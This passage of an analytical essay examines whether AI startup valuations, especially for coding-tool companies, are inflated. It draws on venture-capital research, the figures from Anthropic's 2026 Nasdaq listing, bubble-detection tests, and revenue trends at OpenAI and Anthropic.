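In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner examined more than 4,000 venture investments made from 1987 to 1995. When the money flowing into venture funds doubled, startup prices rose by 7% to 21%, after controlling for the startups' characteristics and stock market prices. The startups funded at these higher prices were no more likely to succeed. Gompers and Lerner concluded that more money was competing for a limited number of good investments.

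Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf's *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013) found a more favourable result among American startups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

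The survivors were no worse, which suggests that investors had not simply lowered their standards. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors in hot markets back riskier and more original ideas, partly because startups can more easily raise their next round. The pattern held even for the most experienced venture firms. However, a company's market value on its first day of trading doesn't prove lasting worth, and some of these startups went public during the internet boom, which they had to allow for in their comparisons.

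Both studies can be right. Suppose investors fund 100 startups in a quiet year, and ten succeed and are worth $1 billion each. In a hot year, only seven of 100 succeed, but they are worth $1.5 billion each.

| | Quiet year | Hot year |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that succeed | 10 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Value of each success | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Value of all 100 startups | $10 billion | $10.5 billion |
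| Price investors pay for all 100 | $4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Value for each dollar paid | $2.50 | $2.19 |

The hot year produces more failures and slightly more total value, but its investors earn less because they paid 20% more. The customers and inventors who build on the successful ideas may still be better off.

Venture fund returns have followed a similar cycle. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan found in *Private Equity Performance* (2014) that the average American venture fund beat the stock market if it started in the 1990s and trailed it if it started in the 2000s. Funds from the early 1990s had bought startups cheaply and could sell them during the internet boom, while funds that started around the peak had to pay boom prices.

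## What do public markets and statistical tests say about today's prices?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which tested its private valuation in the public market and let sceptics bet against its shares.

### Anthropic's listing

Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Two days before its listing, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Strong demand let it sell about 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

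Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed below the $83 offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

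The November and December multiples below use four times third-quarter revenue, which was $17.0 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, funding round | | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May, funding round | | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
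| 19 November, offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | 32 |

The December multiple is probably somewhat too high, because Anthropic's revenue has grown since September. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. If it grew half as fast in the fourth, yearly revenue would be about $84 billion and the multiple about 26.

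The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, uses the same closing price as The Straits Times but reports a value $450 billion lower. The lower value implies about 13.4 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that could be issued through staff awards and convertible notes. With the smaller count, the December multiple is 24 instead of 32.

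Anthropic's sales were roughly $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Its first-day closing price valued the company at 37 or 50 times those sales, depending on the share count. The lower multiple is close to the 40-times level at which most large companies in Ritter's data later trailed the market, and the higher one is above it.

Still, public investors paid more than private investors had. Even at its lowest price on 24 November, Anthropic was worth about a third more than in May, counting the larger number of shares and excluding the cash it raised in the listing. This is good evidence that the May valuation did not simply result from a closed market without sceptics.

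But the public bought only 5% to 7% of the company. Under the plan filed two days before the listing, existing shareholders were to supply 24 million of the 825 million shares, worth about $2 billion at the final offer price. So nearly all of their wealth remained on paper, and large insider sales have not yet tested the price.

The swings since the listing also show how little investors agree about Anthropic's value. The shares reached $123.20 within ten days of their low, according to Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). That was a rise of 63%, or about $860 billion on the larger share count. Anthropic had published its third-quarter results before this trading began. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the fall on 24 November. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*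 (2026) reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive.

A year of trading will be a better test than two weeks. Terrats notes that 11 of the 15 largest American listings since 2006 traded below their offer price after a year. He still expects Anthropic to do well in the long run, but his company builds its products on Anthropic's models.

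### What the listing means for smaller companies

In the first week of December, Cognition's new investors paid 56 times run-rate revenue, while Anthropic's shares traded at about 32 times, so Anthropic's price does not directly support Cognition's multiple. At Anthropic's multiple, Cognition would be worth about $45 billion instead of $78 billion. Recent growth explains little of the gap, since Cognition's run rate rose about 56% between its September and December rounds, not much faster than Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter. Cognition's investors may expect its fast growth to last longer than Anthropic's because Cognition is much smaller.

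The listing is better evidence of demand for AI tools than of future profits for companies that resell Anthropic's models. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in 12 months. Terrats argues that makers of specialised software, including coding tools, use more of the underlying model as they grow. Anthropic can therefore gain whichever of them wins, but a coding startup has to pay for that usage.

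Anthropic's accounts suggest that its customers can't count on that cost falling soon. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is only about 3% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, mainly because it bought expensive computing capacity at short notice. It now has about $80 billion more, some of which it could spend on its own coding tool, Claude Code.

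Private investors can also use a listed company's price to help value startups. PitchBook (2026) expected the gross margin in Anthropic's prospectus to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI, and estimated that a margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%. Comparison with Anthropic's share price could hurt startups if the shares fell and stayed low.

Other AI companies that listed in 2026 are even less similar to the coding startups. SpaceX's shares have traded both far above and far below their June offer price, but most of the company's history is in rockets and satellites. Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January. Zhipu's shares rose about 13% on the first day and MiniMax's roughly doubled, but these gains are better evidence of low offer prices than of lasting value. OpenAI plans to list in 2027. No company that specializes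 in AI coding tools has gone public yet.

### Testing for explosive prices

Economists have tried to detect bubbles from the path of a share price alone. In the simplest model, today's price depends on yesterday's:

price today = δ × price yesterday + random change

For an ordinary share, δ is close to 1, so price changes are mostly unpredictable. If δ is above 1, a higher price leads to a larger expected rise the next day, so the price tends to accelerate along what statisticians call an explosive path.

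Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked for explosive periods in the daily prices of 12 large technology and chip companies, mostly between 2018 and 2026. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate δ from the first part of the share's price history.
2. Subtract 1 and multiply the result by the number of days used.
3. Add one more day of prices and repeat, until the data run out.
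4. Date the start of an episode when the result stays above a threshold for at least two months, and the end when it stays below a second threshold for a month.

The first threshold is the natural logarithm of the number of days, divided by 10, which is 0.69 for 1,000 days. An estimated δ of 1.001 gives 1,000 × (1.001 − 1) = 1, which is above the threshold. An estimate of 1.0005 gives 0.5, which is below it.

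An older version of the test assumes prices are equally volatile throughout, so it can flag turbulent trading as a bubble. It flagged 11 of the 12 companies between 2022 and 2026. Sarkar and Wells's version, which allows volatility to change over time, flagged six. For 2018 to 2020, the older test flagged ten of the 11 companies with enough data, and the new one flagged only Tesla.

| Share or index | Explosive period |
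|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | from around the turn of 2024 to August or September 2024 |
| TSMC | from September 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Alphabet | from October 2025, still under way |
| Micron | from October 2025, still under way |
| Meta, Palantir, Broadcom, ASML | brief episodes |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | no sustained episode |
| Nasdaq index, 2020 to 2026 | none |
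| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 to September 2000 |

These results don't show a market-wide bubble like that of the late 1990s, and they are less certain than a list of dates suggests. Sarkar and Wells set the first threshold at a level that about one in ten bubble-free shares would exceed, so the test might flag one of the 12 companies by chance. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals for δ between 2022 and 2026, only Micron's lay entirely above 1. The test can also miss bubbles. In simulations, it detected 98% of those that began early in the data but only about 64% of those that began halfway through.

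The dates of these episodes are a poor guide to when to sell. Nvidia's episode had ended by September 2024, yet its shares reached a new high of about $147 that November. The Nasdaq episode began in April 1995, when the index stood a little above 800. An investor who sold at that first signal would have received less than one who held until the index's lowest close after the crash, about 1,114 in October 2002.

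A more basic problem is that rapidly improving prospects can produce the same price path as a bubble. If a share price rises by the same percentage every day, at a rate of 20% a year, because the company's profits do, its δ is about 1.0007. After 1,000 days the result is 0.72, just above the threshold, so the test would classify the price as explosive even though the share had never become more expensive relative to profit.

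Real prices are much noisier than that, but the problem remains. Sarkar and Wells link the start of Nvidia's episode to unexpectedly strong earnings in November 2023, and Micron's to investors discovering that its memory chips had become scarce. Both are reasons for a higher fair value. To separate them from speculation, an analyst would have to forecast the companies' cash flows, which is the judgement the test was meant to avoid.

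Neither the test nor Pastor and Veronesi's volatility check can be run on Cognition, which has no daily share price. Anthropic had traded for only 11 days by 4 December.

### Which parts of the AI market look overpriced?

Wang and Chen reach almost the opposite conclusion about where the danger lies. They consider the valuations of the largest listed AI equipment suppliers relatively well supported, because these companies already earn large revenues at high margins. Nvidia, for example, took in $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Wang and Chen see more signs of a bubble among highly valued private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits.

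By that description, AI coding tools belong to one of the riskier groups. But the review is mostly a framework for studying the question. Wang and Chen propose combining cash-flow valuations, tests for explosive price growth, measures of investor sentiment and checks on whether AI investment pays for itself. They describe how a researcher could do this, and base their own conclusion largely on other people's data. Their classification is a reasonable judgement, but it doesn't measure how overpriced any group is.

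Past price run-ups give a rough estimate of the risk of a crash. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

| Rise over two years, relative to the market | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
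|---|---|
| 50% | about 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | about 80% |

Yet average returns after these steep rises were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept gaining. If half of such industries lost 40% and the other half gained 60%, an investor who bought all of them would still make 10%. Even in industries that crashed, prices typically rose for about another six months, by 30% on average, before they peaked. A sceptic who bet against the shares immediately would have lost money during that rise, and might have had to close the bet before prices fell.

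Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when an industry's companies were issuing a lot of new shares. By that measure, 2026 is worrying because SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than $156 billion in the two largest listings on record. However, the crash rates apply to whole industries of listed companies. A startup can fail while its industry thrives, and a buyer of its shares may be unable to sell when prices start to fall.

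### Is revenue still growing fast enough?

AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts' forecasts were closer but also too low.

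This record weakens any argument that today's prices must be wrong because they require unusual growth. Sceptics using ordinary growth rates would have been wrong about both companies two years in a row. But investors also hear forecasts from the companies themselves, and Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so revenue can beat superforecasters' estimates and still fall short of what investors expected.

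That may now be happening at OpenAI. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. It has about $130 billion left, enough for nearly three years at that rate.

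Two flat months don't show that demand for AI has stopped growing. According to the report, they were partly due to a poor reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and Google has been gaining customers. OpenAI says the run rate of its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic's shares barely moved when the news came out on 4 December, which suggests that investors saw a problem at OpenAI more than in the whole market. Yet shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee had also unsettled investors.

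For coding companies, the speed of the change matters more than the reason for it. If one disappointing model can halt growth at a company with $50 billion of revenue, growth could halt just as quickly at a startup whose customers also pay by usage. The forecasts behind a multiple of 56 make little allowance for such a halt.

Sceptics also worry that suppliers are paying for part of the boom. Large cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic buys computing from some of them. The $15 billion is less than Anthropic spent on operations in the third quarter alone, so such investments can't account for most of its spending.

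The greater risk comes from Anthropic's commitments to pay for future capacity. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Damodaran warns in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026) that such commitments expose the company to default, and gives its credit rating as BB+, just below investment grade. If Anthropic's sales stalled as OpenAI's have, its suppliers could lose a customer and much of the value of their shares.

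The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in October 2025, warning that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the prices of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched. That month Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, compared the boom with the late 1990s. He thought a crash would be less likely than some earlier ones to cause a banking crisis, because companies had paid for most of the investment with their own cash rather than debt.

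Those warnings came before Anthropic's value rose roughly fourfold or more from its February level, so anyone who had sold AI shares in response would have missed large gains. But the warnings were about the consequences of a fall in expectations, not its timing. The reassuring part now looks less convincing, because a commitment to buy computing for years ahead, though not a loan, must also be honoured when sales are poor.

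### Why private prices correct slowly

In an ordinary market, pessimists help set the price. Willow is an invented startup that 100 investors have examined. Their estimates of its value are spread evenly between $10 billion and $30 billion, and each investor has enough money to buy 1% of the company.

| What investors have to buy | Price at which they will buy it |
|---|---|
| 4% of the company, in a funding round | about $29 billion |
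| The same 4%, plus 20% that pessimists sell short | about $25 billion |
| Half of the company | about $20 billion |

Each investor has the same opinion of Willow in all three rows. In the funding round, Willow needs only the four most optimistic investors, and the other 96 don't affect the price. Short selling adds to the supply of shares, so less optimistic investors have to buy some too, which lowers the price. The price is lower still if half of the company changes hands.

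This doesn't mean every private price is too high. The four optimists may understand Willow best, and experienced investors may bid less because they know that winning a competitive deal can be a sign that they overestimated the company. But if the optimists are wrong, nobody who knows better can profit by correcting the price.

Indirect bets are a poor substitute for shorting a startup directly. An investor who thinks Cognition is overpriced could short a listed AI company, such as Anthropic. But if Cognition lost its customers to Claude Code, Anthropic's shares might rise, and the investor would lose money despite being right about Cognition.

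Sceptics could bet against Anthropic itself a few days after its listing. By noon on 24 November, traders had exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts on its shares, some betting on further losses and others on a rebound, according to Inquisitr.

Bad news affects private companies differently. When OpenAI's growth stalled, it had no public share price to fall. Instead, it has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought, according to a Financial Times report cited by Forlini. Until it completes a round at a lower price, its latest official valuation remains $852 billion, and funds that value their shares at the last round's price need not report a loss.
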